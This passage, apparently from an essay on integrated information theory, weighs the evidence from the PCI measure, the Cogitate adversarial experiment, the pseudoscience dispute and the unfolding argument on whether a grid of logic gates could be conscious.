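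An engineer could disturb one gate in a grid, record how the others responded and calculate a PCI score from how well the record compresses. But the cutoff of 0.31 is meaningful only because people who scored above and below it told researchers what they had experienced. If a grid scored 0.6, its response would resemble a waking brain's, but we still wouldn't know whether it had an experience. PCI is therefore evidence about which human brains are conscious, but only weak evidence that integration is sufficient for consciousness in anything else.

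### A joint test of two theories

The PCI results fit several theories. To compare them, researchers need an experiment for which the theories predict different results. The Cogitate Consortium arranged one to test IIT against global workspace theory. Supporters of each theory, including Tononi and Dehaene, agreed in advance with neutral researchers on what would count as passing or failing. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025).

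The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, and watched for particular targets. Each image appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The team measured blood flow in the brains of 120 participants and magnetic fields outside the heads of 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients.

IIT's supporters expected the contents of experience to depend on the back of the cortex, which would stay active for as long as a person saw the image. Supporters of global workspace theory expected the prefrontal cortex, at the front, to be involved, responding briefly when the image appeared and again when it vanished. In between, the information would be stored without sustained activity.

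| Question | Prediction from IIT | Prediction from global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does activity reveal what a person sees? | Passed. The back of the cortex revealed both the category of an image and which way a face was turned. | Partly failed. The prefrontal cortex revealed the category, but not reliably the direction. |
| How long does the activity last? | Passed with electrodes inside the skull, but not with magnetic recordings. | Failed. Prefrontal sites responded when the image appeared, but not as predicted when it vanished. |
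| Which areas synchronise? | Failed. Links within the back of the cortex were brief, not sustained. | Failed on the main measure. A second measure found the predicted links with the prefrontal cortex. |

The passes and failures don't all count equally. The consortium had classed the first prediction as non-critical for IIT, because the theory concerns how a system affects itself, not what an outside observer can read from it. It had classed the third as critical for both theories.

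Even the successful predictions were only partly confirmed. Only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the image was visible. Activity there weakly reflected the direction a face was turned, and this signal faded after half a second, although people presumably kept seeing the direction. Global workspace theory did worse on this test, since none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the pattern it predicted.

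IIT's failure on synchronisation is also open to some doubt. In one analysis, only four patients had electrodes in the right places to compare early visual areas with areas that respond to faces. For the main measure, the likelihood ratios in favour of no sustained synchronisation ranged from 1.15, which is almost no evidence, to 4.9, which is moderate. The magnetic recordings also counted against IIT's prediction, with ratios above 3.

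According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later discussion of the experiment, neither theory's central prediction fully held up. The consortium did not declare a winner. It followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that scientists can reasonably keep the core of a theory after a failed prediction by changing the assumptions around it, though a long run of such changes counts against the theory. Supporters of global workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data.

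None of this is much evidence about the grid. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to test the mathematical core of either theory directly, so they tested claims about where in the brain each theory applies. Nobody calculated Φ for the back of the cortex. IIT's supporters chose that region partly because of its anatomy, and they could choose another without changing any of the theory's formulas. Even if all three predictions had succeeded, much of the evidence would also have supported recurrent processing theory, which likewise locates visual experience in feedback between visual areas.

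The experiment also compared different experiences in people who were conscious throughout and could see every image clearly. It could identify which parts of the brain reflect what someone sees, but without an unconscious condition for comparison, it could not show what makes a system conscious at all.

### Disabling neurons that are already silent

A test of IIT's core would need a prediction that follows from causal power and not from activity, and Tononi and Koch offer one. According to IIT, a silent neuron that is able to fire still contributes to the cause-effect power of the cortex, but it stops contributing if researchers disable it with a drug or with light. IIT therefore implies that disabling silent neurons should change a person's experience even though those neurons were already not firing.

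This prediction is relevant to the grid because IIT implies that a grid can be conscious when all its gates are inactive. Many theories that explain consciousness by ongoing activity would predict no change.

It is hard to find out whether the experience has changed, because neural activity produces people's reports. If disabling the silent neurons left all other activity exactly as it was, people would say what they would have said anyway. If they reported a change, some other activity must have changed too, and a rival theory could explain the report by that activity. The experiment could still count against IIT's competitors if the change in activity was of a kind that should be irrelevant according to them, but it could not completely isolate the effect of causal power.

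Researchers can disable neurons more precisely in animals than in healthy people. In February, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), including Koch and Tononi, published a plan for further tests of both theories in monkeys and mice, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. These tests would extend the evidence beyond humans, though researchers would have to infer what a mouse sees from its behavior. Monkeys and mice also both have a cortex, so even if their results agreed, they would be weak evidence about whether a grid is conscious.

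### Is integrated information theory pseudoscience?

The Cogitate researchers first presented results at a conference in New York in June 2023, and some news reports gave the impression that IIT had come out ahead. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiments had tested predictions with little logical connection to IIT's core, and that IIT should be called pseudoscience until someone could test it as a whole. They also worried that the theory would influence decisions about coma patients, abortion and AI.

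The letter also described some of IIT's strange verdicts. Under IIT, it noted, an inactive grid of logic gates might be conscious, possibly more so than a human, and the theory probably also attributes consciousness to clumps of brain tissue grown in a dish and to very early fetuses.

These verdicts might show that IIT is false, but they can't by themselves show that it is unscientific, since a scientific theory can be absurd and wrong. Aaronson rejected IIT because of such verdicts but praised it for being precise enough to refute. The two charges are also in tension when both rest on these verdicts. If we know that the grid is unconscious, IIT's verdict is testable and false. If we can't know, the verdict is untestable, but then its absurdity gives us little reason to reject the theory.

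Aaronson connected the two charges at a New York University workshop in 2015. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* reports that he accused IIT's defenders of playing "heads I win, tails you lose", because they trusted common sense about the cerebellum but not about the grid. If defenders can choose when to trust common sense, no verdict could count against IIT.

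This is a complaint about how people defend IIT. Tononi and Boly can answer it by keeping to their view that we can validate the theory only in ourselves. Aaronson's verdict on the grid and their own would then both be untested.

The dispute moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025, when a group of critics writing as "IIT-Concerned" argued that IIT is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and colleagues answered that IIT accounts for subjective experience in objective, testable terms. They thought the accusation revealed a crisis in the dominant approach, which tries to explain consciousness by computation and function.

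In a third article, Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth critically assessed the charge of pseudoscience and looked for lessons for the field in the clash. They called for a science of consciousness "beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness"; Tononi and colleagues had used the second term in their title. In a 2026 article, Barrett and colleagues, including Seth, found the kind of panpsychism that IIT implies unproblematic for the theory. They were much more troubled that Φ has no clear definition for real physical systems.

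That seems to be the right worry. A theory can have untestable implications and still be scientific if we can test others. But if nobody can determine the value of Φ for a brain, nobody can compare the theory's central quantity with what a person reports. This would be a serious problem even if IIT implied nothing about a grid. The experiments so far have not tested the theory's core, as the critics say, though Tononi and colleagues are right that it has led to predictions about brains that could fail, and one did fail in the Cogitate experiment.

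### The unfolding argument

The shortage of tests so far doesn't show that IIT is untestable in principle, but Doerig and colleagues gave an argument for that claim in 2019. SelfAwarePatterns' *The unfolding argument* (2019), a blog post about their paper, explains that the argument applies to theories that identify consciousness with causal structure, including IIT and recurrent processing theory. These theories imply that an unfolded copy of a conscious brain, a copy that has no feedback but behaves the same way, would be unconscious. Because researchers test theories against what people say and do, they could not confirm that the theories are right about this difference.

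Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or outside science. They argue that researchers can't settle the question by looking inside the networks, because we would first need to know which internal features matter for consciousness.

Some of IIT's predictions can still be tested. For example, finding that PCI stays low in people who report vivid dreams would count against the theory. Doerig and colleagues' argument applies to the claim that causal structure matters beyond what a system does, and the verdict on the grid depends on that claim.

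Defenders of IIT reply that our evidence includes our own experience as well as behaviour. I don't find out that I am in pain by listening to what I say. If researchers examine my brain and find that it is full of feedback, I know of at least one system with feedback that is conscious. I have no such knowledge about an unfolded copy of me, even if it talks as I do. The argument therefore leaves out the evidence that made people look for a theory of consciousness.

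This is a good reply to anyone who accepts only behavioural evidence. But my experience shows only that my brain, with all its features, is enough for consciousness. It doesn't show whether the feedback is what matters or whether something that did the same job without feedback would also be enough.

The most direct test of a grid would be to connect one to a person. Suppose surgeons replace a damaged patch of someone's visual cortex with a grid of physical gates, and later replace the grid with an ordinary computer that sends exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain. Under IIT, the grid could become part of what produces the patient's experience, but the computer could not. Yet the areas that control speech receive the same signals in both cases, so the patient gives the same report. If memory depends on those signals too, the patient will not remember a difference either.

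A functionalist, who expects the patient to have the same experience with either device, faces the same obstacle. The patient would report no change, as functionalism predicts, but IIT also predicts that report.
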